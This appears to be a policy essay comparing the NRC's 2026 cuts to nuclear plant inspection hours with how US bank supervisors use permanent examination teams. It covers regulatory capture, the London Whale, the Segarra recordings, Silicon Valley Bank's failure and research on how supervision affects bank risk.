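This is the source of the 38% reduction that the NRC announced. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that the commissioners approved most of the plan on 25 March 2026 but changed two parts. The staff had wanted to replace the existing engineering inspections with a smaller one every year. The commissioners made it every three years, which lowers the average from 175 hours a year to about 58, according to NRC slides. They also kept a team inspection that the staff had wanted to drop, which examines how well a company finds and fixes its own problems, but made it every three years with two fewer inspectors. The total cut will be larger than 38% unless the team inspection uses up all the hours saved on engineering.

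The NRC approved security changes separately in early April. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) puts the new total at 149 to 170 hours a year. The NRC currently leads mock attacks that test a plant's guards, but by 2028 the companies will lead them while the NRC watches.

### What happens to the residents

When NRC staff planned the cuts, they assumed that every plant would keep its resident inspectors, because the staff valued daily observation and a quick response to events. That assumption covers only the large reactors running today. The NRC has yet to decide whether to place resident inspectors at the smaller and more advanced reactors that companies hope to build.

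Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that the NRC eliminated five of the resident inspectors' procedures and moved the most important parts into others. Overall, the staff expected required inspections by residents to fall by 232 hours a year at each site. They proposed that residents spend 100 to 140 of those hours helping with engineering, security, emergency planning and other work that regional specialists used to do. In the remaining time, residents would stand in for absent colleagues or join extra inspections after an event.

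The cuts therefore fall mainly on the regional offices. The staff expected them to significantly affect regional staffing, and the commissioners want regional inspectors trained to work on licensing as well, because the agency's focus is shifting "from oversight to licensing". A plant will still have people on site every day but will see fewer specialists, and Davis-Besse shows what resident inspectors may miss without them. The same staff paper reduces the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, citing survey results and the industry's good performance. One of the five eliminated procedures was devoted to flood protection, which inspectors can still examine during other inspections.

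Another of the five covered the checking of performance indicators. NRC inspectors had said the checking took more time than it was worth, and it had rarely turned up an error large enough to move a plant to another column. Those are reasonable grounds for checking less often, but the companies produce these figures themselves, and the figures may have been accurate partly because someone was checking them.

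### The case for fewer hours

The NRC staff based their case on 25 years of results. The number of events that could have led towards core damage fell by about 60%. Since 2020 reactors have had roughly half as many emergency shutdowns a year as in the first five years of the process, despite a slight recent rise. Findings worse than Green were about 70% less common after 2015 than before, although some of that drop came from changes to the security thresholds. Over the whole period, baseline hours fell by only 7%.

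*Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* argued that better performance justified less oversight. Weaver also cited the backup equipment that plants added after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which made the reactors themselves less risky.

Some inspections had also produced little for the time they took. Over ten years, inspectors recorded 972 findings under the procedure for checking how companies handle their own problems. Only 12 were White, and none of those came from the special team inspection. Resident and regional inspectors were more likely to find significant problems in their daily work or when following up a particular issue.

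This evidence supports trimming the inspections that rarely find anything. It is weaker support for cutting inspection hours by more than a third, because the plants achieved these results while the NRC was inspecting them for about 2,000 hours a year, and nobody knows how they would have performed with 1,245. The staff acknowledged that they could not work out from the trends exactly how many hours the NRC needs.

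### The case against

*Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026) supports most of the plan but gives the best argument for caution. Marzano argued that engineering inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing, so they mostly report Green findings. If the NRC judges their work by how serious the findings are, it will undervalue inspections that catch problems early. He supported the smaller engineering inspection partly because it would happen every year, and wanted the NRC to review the results before inspecting less often. The commissioners instead moved immediately to an inspection every three years. They also scheduled a review of the new engineering programme after 24 months, before its first three-year cycle is complete.

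A change in what counts as a finding makes this problem worse. The commissioners raised the threshold so that an issue generally counts only if it had some actual effect, such as an unplanned shutdown or equipment that could not do its job. If a safety system has lost some margin but still works, inspectors will treat the issue as minor. The company must still correct it, but the public will see fewer Green findings. The engineering inspections may look even less productive at the next review, although inspectors are finding the same things. At least one employee formally disagreed with the new threshold in a document that the NRC has not released.

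Marzano also worried about the load on resident inspectors and wanted the NRC to train them for their new duties. The commissioners agreed to provide the training. The staff's own list of drawbacks includes the risk that smaller teams might miss hidden design faults and a possible delay in spotting the first signs of decline.

Other critics see the cuts as part of a loss of independence. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to Japan, where regulators had grown too close to the power company before Fukushima and the company's own inspections had missed problems. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, also quoted an NRC employee who said that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find". Two federal inspectors still work at every plant, so the comparison with Japan goes too far, but companies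 will do more of the checking themselves, as Marzano also noted in milder words. In a September letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators asked the NRC to justify each change and questioned whether it had studied their combined effect.

The NRC plans to assess the new programme by December 2028, and the commissioners said the agency could change the inspections again if safety declined significantly. That would require experienced inspectors. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a Senate hearing in 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Many of those who left were senior experts, and a new hire would need years to gain the same expertise.

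## Large banks and how permanent examination teams work

Bank regulators have already tried something like the NRC's cuts. In the early 1980s the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, began to rely less on visits and more on computers to spot signs of trouble remotely. A federal hiring freeze accelerated the shift. The OCC's *Evolution of Bank Supervision* records that its examiner staff shrank by 20% while the number of troubled banks rose. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, also shifted towards off-site work. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, improved its off-site methods but largely kept up its annual examinations, according to the FDIC's *Bank Examination and Enforcement*.

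In May 1984 the government rescued Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that the OCC supervised. The FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"* calls this the largest bank resolution in US history to that point, and says some members of Congress questioned whether the OCC had supervised the bank effectively. A House subcommittee investigated both the supervision and the rescue, and published its inquiry as the House Banking Committee's *Continental Illinois National Bank* (1985).

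In the 1980s, banks and savings institutions failed in numbers not seen since the Great Depression. By the end of the decade, the OCC had concluded that off-site monitoring could add to examinations but not replace them. It then placed resident examiners inside the 11 largest banks, whose failure would do the most damage to the system. The OCC's own history of the decade gives this explanation without mentioning Continental. Continental probably influenced the choice of the largest banks, though, since it had shown how much trouble one large bank could cause.

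These first residents worked more or less alone. American Banker's *OCC Restructures Supervision Of Big Banks, Trading Activities* describes a later plan to replace the single examiner at each of the 12 largest banking companies with dedicated teams at the 20 largest. One team would examine every national bank a company owned, even if it owned 37 in 12 states. An OCC spokeswoman said there would be no learning curve, because the examiners would "know the bank". By 2001, 350 of the OCC's 1,980 examiners were supervising the 30 largest national banks, about 12 for each, according to CU Times' *OCC Restructures for Largest Banks* (2001).

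The OCC needed examiners who knew the bank partly because it had changed how it examined banks. In the 1990s it formally tied supervision to the risks each bank took, so examiners had to decide which parts of a bank to look at closely and which to leave. *Risk-Focused Bank Examinations*, a GAO report, points out that this approach relies on the examiner's judgment and gives some operations less scrutiny. An examiner who sees the bank every day should make these choices better than one who only visits.

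The OCC also says more regular contact improved relations, and bankers came to see examiners as an asset instead of an adversary. That could mean that examiners were getting better information, or that they were becoming too accommodating. The inquiries after the 2008 financial crisis investigated the second possibility.

### A New York team in 2014

A large American banking group usually has at least two federal supervisors. The OCC supervises the national bank, and the Federal Reserve supervises the holding company that owns it, using the OCC's reports as far as it can. Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2015), in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, describe how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York did this work in 2014. They worked at the New York Fed and had access to supervisors' time records, which outsiders rarely see. They did not try to judge whether the supervision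 was effective.

The New York Fed supervised 12 of the 16 financial companies that the Federal Reserve considered most important to the financial system. Each company had its own supervisory team of 9 to 21 people, with an average of 13. An average of about nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash, also worked with each team.

The team's structure followed the company's. The senior supervisory officer, who led the team, dealt with the chief executive and the board. Financial analysts met the chief financial officer, and other team members covered the main businesses or matters such as pay and emergency planning. Risk specialists talked to the company's risk managers and internal auditors. Before 2011 these specialists moved from company to company as examinations required. After a reorganisation that year, the share who spent at least two-thirds of their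 time on one company rose from under 5% to over 30%.

Team members could stay with a company for five years, and team leaders could get extensions only in special circumstances. In practice, leaders had been leaving after an average of about 2.3 years. Such short stays protect against capture, but they are shorter than the three years most NRC staff favoured for a nuclear plant, and a global bank is probably no easier to learn.

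### The plan, the meetings and the reports

At the start of each year, a team listed the main risks at its company and wrote a supervision plan, which set out what it would monitor, what it would examine and how many staff it needed. It tried to leave some time for surprises. A national committee set the final priorities and reviewed the plan with the team twice a year.

The New York Fed did not show the company this plan. OCC examiners, by contrast, should discuss their strategy with the bank's managers when they draw it up and whenever they change it, according to the agency's handbook, *Large Bank Supervision* (2018). A bank that knows the plan can have the right people and records ready, but it can also tidy up the areas to be examined before the examiners arrive.

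The team spent most of the year on meetings and reading. Some meetings had an agenda, and others were open-ended so that managers could say what they thought was important. These meetings were liaison, but the team also used them to test the company. Supervisors might ask how a manager "got comfortable" with a decision or what analysis lay behind it. They often put the same question to several people, because conflicting answers could point to a problem.

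The team also received daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on the company's businesses, risks and internal controls. It could ask for any other report or data the company produced. Supervisors were especially interested in what the company sent to its own senior managers and directors, because this showed how much the people making decisions knew. The team had far too much material to study in detail, so it mainly looked for changes from earlier reports.

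The time records show how much of the work this routine took up. In 2014 the New York Fed's staff on these companies put in hours equivalent to 189 full-time people:

| Activity | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring and everything else | 113 | 60% |
| Reviews across several companies | 30 | 16% |
| Examinations of one company | 25 | 13% |
| Special monitoring projects | 21 | 11% |

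The shares are approximate because staff classified their own hours and the first row also includes work unrelated to supervision. Even so, formal examination of a single company took up only a small part of a permanent team's year.

Each quarter, OCC examiners should review the bank's accounts and update their view of seven kinds of risk, including credit, liquidity and operational risk, generally within 55 days of the quarter's end. For each kind, they judge how much risk the bank has taken on, how well it manages that risk, and whether the overall level is likely to rise or fall over the next 12 months. Examiners can revise the plan if these judgments change.

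### Targeted examinations

When something in the meetings or reports worried a New York team, the team could start a special monitoring project, which the Federal Reserve calls "enhanced continuous monitoring". The team might ask for extra data, question managers in detail and check a few transactions. For a more formal review, it could open a targeted examination, which usually looks at one business or risk and compares what the company does with its own policies, the regulator's standards or the practice of similar firms.

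A formal examination had more steps. The team wrote to the company to announce it and request information. It set out the questions and tests in a scope memo, did the work, and recorded its conclusions in further memos. It then presented the results at a closing meeting and sent a written report. Other supervisors reviewed each stage.

Sometimes this procedure was the only real difference between a monitoring project and a formal examination. Eisenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the meetings, data requests and tests could be identical, and that either could end in an order to the company. Supervisors often preferred monitoring projects because they were quicker and more flexible. The advantage of a formal examination was that managers officially set aside staff time for it. A permanent team's monitoring can therefore turn into an audit without anyone deciding to start one.

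When the OCC examines a bank's credit card business, for example, examiners might look at whether customers will repay, how much the bank loses to fraud and processing errors, how low introductory rates affect its interest income, and whether it explains its terms properly. They mainly check the bank's controls because they cannot go through every account.

OCC examiners rate the bank's internal audit programme and use the rating to decide how far they can rely on the auditors' work. They can limit how many of the auditors' working papers they read, but they must read some in every examination cycle. If they doubt the audit results, they can test the bank's records themselves, though they very rarely ask customers to confirm the records.

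### The full-scope examination and the rating

US law requires a full-scope, on-site examination of every insured bank every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank meets certain conditions. Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks* reports that a new rule could extend the longer interval to nearly 200 more banks. At a small bank, the examination is still close to the traditional model, in which examiners assess the bank's finances and operations on a particular date.

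At a midsize or large bank, the OCC bases the full-scope examination on the monitoring and targeted examinations from the whole cycle, instead of making a separate visit. It checks that they cover everything the law and its own standards require, then issues a report of examination. Examiners must do some of the work on site, but they decide how much. The periodic audit of a large bank is therefore largely a summary of work its permanent team has already done.

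The report includes the bank's rating. The OCC scores banks from 1 (the best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The system is called CAMELS, after the initials of these six components. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses, and liquidity is the bank's ability to pay out cash when people ask for it. Examiners also give an overall score that takes all six into account. They must assign ratings at least once a year and can change them sooner if the bank's condition changes.

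In 2014 the Federal Reserve rated holding companies on the same scale but with different components, including risk management and financial condition. The team proposed a rating and explained it in writing. Other supervisors reviewed the proposal, and the national committee made the final decision, usually for all the largest companies at once so that it could compare them. This gave people who did not meet the company's managers every week a chance to notice if a team had become too generous.

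A poor rating can stop a bank from merging with another bank or opening branches. Banks are not rated against one another, so every bank's rating can fall in a bad year. However, supervisors may not be consistent over time. Eisenbach and colleagues cite research that found supervisors' strictness in rating banks varied over the business cycle.

### The written demand and what follows it

Supervisors usually begin with a letter that sets out a "matter requiring attention", or MRA, which describes a problem and sets a deadline for the company to fix it. They use the urgent version, a "matter requiring immediate attention", for serious risks, major violations or earlier criticisms that the company has neglected. The company writes a plan, and the team reviews it and checks whether the company carries it out. Before closing the matter, the team must also believe the improvement will last.

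Eisenbach and colleagues counted the actions that the New York Fed's largest companies received between January 2011 and November 2014, rounded to the nearest ten:

| Action | Number | How it works | Normally public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | 1,340 | Supervisors demand a correction within a reasonable time | No |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | 160 | Supervisors demand a correction at once | No |
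| Memorandum of understanding or similar agreement | 20 | The company agrees to fix several problems, often under restrictions | No |
| Formal action | 20 | A written agreement, an order or a fine, with legal force | Mostly yes |

Supervisors issued about 75 letters of the two kinds for every formal action. A formal action can require a company to limit its growth or sell part of its business, and the Federal Reserve can impose a "cease and desist" order without the company's consent. The letters are based on supervisory practice rather than a specific legal power. Supervisors can take harsher action if a company neglects a letter, and they can skip the letter if the problem is serious enough.

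Banks were slow to resolve MRAs. About half were still open at the end of the period, after an average of 1.7 years, and those that supervisors had closed had taken an average of 1.4 years. The figures don't show whether banks needed that long, for example to replace a computer system or rebuild a department, or whether the examination teams were too patient.

Unlike the NRC, bank supervisors keep their ratings and most of their letters confidential. A published warning could lead frightened depositors to withdraw their money, but confidentiality means that the public often first learns of a problem when supervisors take formal action or the bank fails. An August 2026 rule from the OCC and the FDIC narrowed the grounds for an MRA, as National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* (2026) describes.

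### Horizontal reviews

A team that works on only one bank can easily lose track of what is normal elsewhere. Supervisors deal with this partly through horizontal reviews, in which they examine the same question at several banks at once. For example, a review might find that nine banks can calculate within a day how much they would lose if a large trading partner failed, while a tenth needs two weeks. Without that comparison, the tenth bank's examiners might never have noticed that it was slow.

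The oldest example that Eisenbach and colleagues describe is a joint annual review of large loans shared by several banks, which federal regulators have run since 1977. In 2014 the programme covered loans of at least $20 million shared by three or more supervised institutions. Without this review, examiners at one bank might judge a loan sound while examiners at another judged it doubtful.

The largest review in 2014 was the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review. The Federal Reserve used it to assess whether 31 companies had enough capital and planned properly for their future needs. If it objected to a company's plan, it could restrict the company's dividends and share buybacks. A similar review covered liquidity, and another covered how the very largest companies would recover from a crisis or close down in an orderly way. These reviews were annual or continuous, unlike an ordinary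 horizontal examination, which happens once, and their results counted toward each company's rating.

Horizontal reviews can also uncover dangers that no single team can see. For example, a bank may plan to sell certain assets quickly in a crisis. If every large bank has the same plan, they will all try to sell at once and drive the price down. Each team could reasonably approve of its own bank's plan even though the plans together leave the system fragile.

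Work that covers several companies takes time that teams could spend on their own banks. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that about half of the teams' work concerned more than one company. Only 16% of hours were recorded as horizontal reviews, so some of the other projects must have covered several companies too. The staff already had more work than they could manage, and a team that suspected a problem at its own bank had to compete for specialists with projects that the national committee wanted done everywhere.

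Team members with the same job at different companies met most weeks at the New York Fed to share what they learned, joined by supervisors from other parts of the Federal Reserve. This gave the bank supervisors a standing group of peers with whom to compare findings, whereas a nuclear resident inspector has the regional office for such comparisons.

### How growth brings a permanent team

A small bank sees its examiners mainly at examination time, and a very large one has them all year. The OCC decides where a bank belongs mostly by its assets, and it has raised the thresholds a great deal. An older edition of the OCC's *Community Bank Supervision* generally treated banks with less than $1 billion as community banks and moved them to the large-bank process as they grew in size and complexity. In September 2025 the OCC (2025) announced three new groups, which took effect on 1 October:

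| Assets | OCC group |
|---|---|
| Up to $30 billion | Community banks |
| $30 billion to $500 billion | Regional and midsize institutions |
| Over $500 billion, or any bank with a foreign parent | Large and global institutions |

The OCC's handbook for large banks still uses the older categories of midsize and large. Under the handbook, the OCC assigns every bank in either category a full-time examiner-in-charge, who leads a team in supervising it day to day, and assigns examiners to work full time at the largest and most complex banks. If the OCC applies the handbook to the new groups in the obvious way, a bank will get its own full-time examiner-in-charge at about $30 billion in assets and may get a resident team only when it is much larger, though the OCC did not promise either in the announcement.

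The OCC has also dropped its own fixed schedule for in-depth work at community banks and left more to examiners' discretion, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Take Steps To Refocus Supervision*. The law still requires a full-scope examination every 12 to 18 months.

Banks face other requirements as they grow. Once a bank has more than $10 billion in assets, a separate agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, takes over its examinations under most consumer finance laws. The OCC's handbook requires banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a written framework for controlling their risks. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion, as Mendez (2025) reported in *OCC OKs Heightened Standards For Large Insured National Banks*.

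The Federal Reserve groups banks in its own way, and for the very largest companies it considers their importance to the financial system as well as their size. Staffing can increase gradually with a bank's complexity and importance. In New York in 2014, the Federal Reserve had 32 supervisors for about 25 foreign banking groups that were large but not among the most important. One person might cover a simple bank, sometimes along with other banks from the same region, while a more complex bank had two or three people. Only the most important foreign banks had dedicated teams like those that supervised the big American companies.

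Any threshold causes problems when a bank is growing fast. The new team has to learn the bank while it is changing, and supervisors who wait for the bank to cross the threshold will start late. Silicon Valley Bank moved into a higher Federal Reserve supervisory group in 2021, only two years before it failed.

### A desk at the bank or at the regulator

British supervisors mostly work from the regulator's own offices, visiting banks for meetings and reviews and studying their reports in between. The OCC instead gave its examiners desks in the banks, as did the New York Fed until shortly before 2014. The bank provided a separate area with controlled access, which put the team close to senior managers and let it use the bank's internal systems.

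The case for stationing supervisors on site is weaker in banking than in nuclear power. A resident inspector at Hope Creek can see whether a valve is open or an operator is paying attention. Bank supervisors get most of what they need from documents, data and conversations, and once they could access banks' systems remotely, working in the building added little beyond chance conversations.

The New York Fed decided to move its supervisory teams for the largest companies back to its own offices permanently. The teams had spent about 90% of their hours on site at the companies over the previous decade, but only about 55% in 2014. The New York Fed wanted supervisors of different banks to share information more easily and to keep their independence. The teams remained assigned to the same companies, with the same access to people and records.

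American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks* reported that a review by foreign supervisors gave the OCC similar advice, recommending that it move its resident examiners into shared offices. The OCC followed this advice only in part, deciding to have fewer residents and to rotate, every five years, those who needed to stay on site, according to American Banker's *OCC Plans to Rotate Resident Examiners at Large Banks*.

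## Large banks after 2008

The dispute over where bank examiners should sit was part of a larger dispute about whether they had become too lenient. Some banks with permanent teams of examiners still needed public money to survive the 2008 financial crisis. Several inquiries then looked at what the examiners had known and why they had done so little about it.

### What the New York Fed's supervisors told Beim

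In 2009 William Dudley, the new president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to find out what its supervisors had missed. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen current and former officials. His report stayed confidential until Congress's commission on the financial crisis released it.

Many of the supervisors thought they had deferred too much to the banks when looking for problems and pressing for corrections. One claimed to have seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim also found that staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, and that the New York Fed's habit of seeking consensus weakened criticism as it passed up the hierarchy. He recommended hiring experts who would speak up, and protecting them when they did.

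Examiners who defer to the bank and examiners who defer to their own bosses both end up writing mild letters, but the two problems need different remedies. Moving examiners out of the bank's offices may make them less deferential to the bank, but it does nothing about their deference to their bosses.

Beim relied on a few insiders looking back after a disaster. He did not compare teams that had done badly with teams that had done well, so he could not show that deference caused the failures. But the insiders' testimony deserves some weight, because officials have little reason to exaggerate their own agency's weakness.

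### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, made the trades. Other traders called the trader responsible the London Whale because his positions were so large. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations collected about 90,000 documents, interviewed bank staff and regulators, and published its report in March 2013.

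The OCC had roughly 65 examiners at the bank. In late 2010 they told the investment office to document how it made its investment decisions. The head of the office objected strongly, and the OCC did not make sure that she complied. The portfolio grew from a nominal $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

During those months the office broke its own risk limits more than 300 times. The bank reported some of the breaches to the OCC in its routine documents, but examiners did not follow up. In January the bank switched to a new risk model that cut the office's measured risk by about half. Some regular reports stopped arriving, and the OCC was slow to notice. When newspapers wrote about the trades in April, examiners asked questions and at first accepted the bank's reassurances.

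The subcommittee blamed the bank first, for withholding information and playing down the losses. It also criticised the OCC for tolerating the bank's resistance. Both criticisms seem fair. A permanent team of examiners cannot act on a report the bank never sends, but because it sees the bank every day, it should be the first to notice that the report is missing.

The senators studied only one bank, which they chose because it had lost a great deal of money. They could not count the times the same examiners had stopped a bad trade, since a loss that never happens leaves little record. The report is therefore good evidence of how a large team can fail, but not of how often this happens.

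### Carmen Segarra's recordings

The New York Fed hired more experts after the crisis. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks comply with the law. ProPublica describes her as "exactly what Beim ordered". The New York Fed placed her inside Goldman Sachs in November 2011 and dismissed her seven months later.

Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She sued, claiming that her superiors had retaliated because she would not back down. A judge dismissed the case in 2014 without ruling on its merits, because the facts did not fit the statute she had relied on. A document in the case disclosed that she had secretly recorded her colleagues. ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes* reports that the recordings total about 46 hours.

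ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts from the recordings on 26 September 2014. In the best-known excerpt, from This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra* (2014), the senior Fed official at Goldman calls one of the bank's deals "legal but shady". Goldman was being paid to hold shares for the Spanish bank Santander, which helped Santander meet a capital requirement. The Fed's team questioned Goldman about the deal but did not stop it. Afterwards one examiner worried that hard questions might discourage Goldman from telling the Fed about such deals in future.

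A permanent team has reason to worry about offending managers, because it depends on them to volunteer information, and they will volunteer less if every disclosure leads to a reprimand. But an examiner who never uses the information, for fear of losing it, gets no benefit from having it. The Fed had legal power to demand whatever it wanted from Goldman, so it could have risked being less polite.

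The New York Fed (2014) replied the same day that it "categorically rejects" the allegations about the integrity of its supervision, and said that each large firm had its own examination team. It had also told the journalists, in a statement PBS quoted, that it dismissed Segarra "entirely on performance grounds". At a press conference on 17 December, Federal Reserve chair Janet Yellen defended Dudley and expressed a "good deal of confidence" in the supervision of the largest banks, American Banker reported. The Fed had already begun reviewing its large-bank programme.

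Dudley offered a different defence at a Senate hearing that November. He compared a supervisor to a fire warden, who makes sure a building will not burn down, while his critics wanted a police officer on the beat. The comparison explains much of their disagreement, because someone who expects a police officer will see collusion in a friendly conversation that a fire warden would consider ordinary work.

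The recordings are rare direct evidence of how supervisors talk in private. But they come from one dismissed employee, who chose when to record, and the public heard only what journalists selected. They cannot establish why she lost her job, but they support Beim's point about consensus, because much of the pressure on Segarra to soften her view came from other Fed staff.

### Moving desks and checking safeguards

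Before the recordings became public, the OCC asked outsiders to review how it supervised midsize and large banks. Jonathan Fiechter, a former official of the OCC and the International Monetary Fund, led a team that included senior supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore. In December 2013, the team advised the OCC to take its resident examiners out of the banks. In response, the OCC compromised by reducing the number of residents and rotating them every five years.

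The reviewers came from countries whose banks had survived the crisis fairly well and whose supervisors did not generally station examiners inside them. This gave their advice some authority. But those countries had different mortgage markets and fewer large banks than the United States, so their success does not prove that examiners work better from a distance. The reviewers gave an expert opinion and did not measure what happened to banks when examiners left.

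GAO's 2019 report *OCC Could Better Address Risk of Regulatory Capture* reviewed the OCC's policies against capture and how staff applied them at large banks. Its recommendations were largely about keeping better records of supervisory decisions and managing conflicts of interest. Colleagues may drop an examiner's draft criticism during internal review. If nobody records why, an outsider cannot tell whether they corrected a mistake or gave in to the bank.

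GAO assessed the safeguards but did not try to establish whether examiners had been captured. The quality of an agency's files does not establish how strict the agency is.

### What happens to banks when supervision changes

None of these inquiries could determine how the banks would have behaved if examiners had been fewer or further away. Simply comparing closely watched banks with others does not help, because supervisors spend more time on banks they already consider risky. Economists have therefore looked for cases where the amount or type of supervision changed for reasons unrelated to a bank's perceived risk.

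*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compares banking companies of the same size that rank differently within their Federal Reserve districts. The Federal Reserve has 12 districts, and each district's Reserve Bank gives extra attention to the largest companies in its area. A company among the five largest in one district might rank much lower in another, so companies of the same size can receive different amounts of attention.

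Companies that got more attention from supervisors because of their local rank made less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is the best evidence that supervisors' time makes banks safer with little harm to their business. The evidence is about how much attention banks get, not where examiners sit, and it is weakest for giants such as JPMorgan, because there is no company of similar size with a lower local rank to compare them with.

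John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied a sudden loss of supervision. In 1983 the office that oversaw savings institutions in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas for reasons unrelated to anything the institutions had done. About three-quarters of the supervisory staff chose not to go, so for a time the region had far fewer examinations and fewer experienced examiners.

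In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), Kandrac and Schlusche found that after the authorities moved a supervisory office and lost most of its staff, institutions in the region grew faster and took more risk than those elsewhere, and more of them later failed. A healthy modern bank would probably react less, because many savings institutions of the 1980s had little capital left to lose, which gave their owners an unusually strong reason to gamble. The authorities had not intended to lose the staff, so the episode is also a warning about relocating offices.

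Distance seems to matter even when an agency keeps its staff. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), by Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela, examines what happened to banks after the OCC closed the field offices that supervised them. These banks paid out more cash to their owners, relied more on borrowed money and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby.

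Supervision became less strict after local examiners' offices closed, which suggests that what examiners learned by being close outweighed any leniency from capture. But unlike examiners stationed inside a bank, those in a field office supervise many banks and return to their own colleagues at the end of the day, much as the New York Fed's teams now do. The result therefore supports local offices more clearly than it supports placing examiners inside banks.

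In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi tested whether it matters who examines a bank. Many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examinations on a schedule fixed by law, so the study could compare the ratings that two supervisors gave the same bank under the same rules.

One study found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks under federal examination also reported more bad loans and held more capital. Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed. The study found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks. The difference in leniency was related to how much weight state examiners gave to the local economy and, to a lesser extent, to their resources.

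This is a form of shared outlook, since a state official may sincerely believe that a strict rating will hurt local borrowers. A one-year ban on working for the bank would not change that belief. Alternation helped because the second examiner came from another agency with different concerns. These results only partly support rotating people within a single agency, as the OCC does, because the replacement may have the same concerns as the last person.

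### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, held deposits mainly for technology companies and their investors. Its parent company's assets roughly tripled in two years, from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of what its supervisors had done in April 2023, seven weeks after the bank failed. The main dates were these:

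| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | The Fed moves the company from its group for regional banks to its group for those above $100 billion |
| November 2021 | The new team issues six findings on how the bank manages its liquidity |
| May 2022 | It issues three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | It issues its first ratings, marks down governance and begins to prepare an enforcement agreement |
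| 10 March 2023 | The bank fails with 31 findings open and the agreement unfinished |

A small team in the regional group had applied lighter standards. The new team was larger and stricter, but it had to learn about a bank that was changing quickly, and it took 18 months to issue its first ratings. Until then, the company kept the satisfactory ratings the previous team had given it when it was much smaller.

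Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. More than 90% of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for about $100 billion more by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank.

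Supervisors already knew that the bank's liquidity planning was weak and that its managers had changed the assumptions in their interest-rate model to get a better result. But they did not issue a finding on interest-rate risk until late 2022, and they did not connect the two problems. The team was finding faults faster than it was getting them fixed. The bank had 31 open findings, about three times the usual number for similar banks, so the team was hardly friendly to it.

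The pace of supervision was also typical. The bank failed 16 months after the first liquidity findings, about as long as the largest companies supervised by the New York Fed had taken, on average, to close a matter requiring attention. That pace had been tolerable at banks that changed slowly, but it was far too slow for a bank that had tripled in size.

Barr blamed the bank's managers and directors first. He also blamed the Fed's loosening of its rules after a 2018 law, and a change in attitude that made supervisors feel they needed more evidence before acting. The new rules included long transition periods, so the company would not have faced its first full stress test until 2024, three years after it crossed $100 billion. Barr's review was frank about the Fed's mistakes, but he favoured stricter rules, and critics including Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, thought the review put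 too much weight on the loosening.

Whichever side is right about the rules, the handover failed because the Fed waited for the formal transfer before involving its large-bank team. The Fed could see from the bank's quarterly accounts that it would soon cross the threshold. It could have sent members of that team to work with the regional team in 2020, while there was still time to learn the business. Instead, the bank had its least experienced supervisors when it was growing fastest.

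### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision in June 2025, drew a different lesson from the failure. She thought examiners had spent too much time on governance, paperwork and procedure and too little on the interest-rate and liquidity risks that destroyed the bank. She also noted that about two-thirds of the largest companies had unsatisfactory ratings in 2024, although most met the Fed's expectations for capital and liquidity. The gap between these ratings and the banks' apparent financial health may mean that the ratings measure the wrong thing.

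The Fed and the OCC stopped examining banks for "reputation risk" in 2025. Supporters argued that examiners had used this vague idea to pressure banks to drop lawful customers the examiners disliked. This complaint is the opposite of capture, but both problems stem from examiners' wide discretion and confidential powers, which allow them to be too harsh as easily as too lenient.

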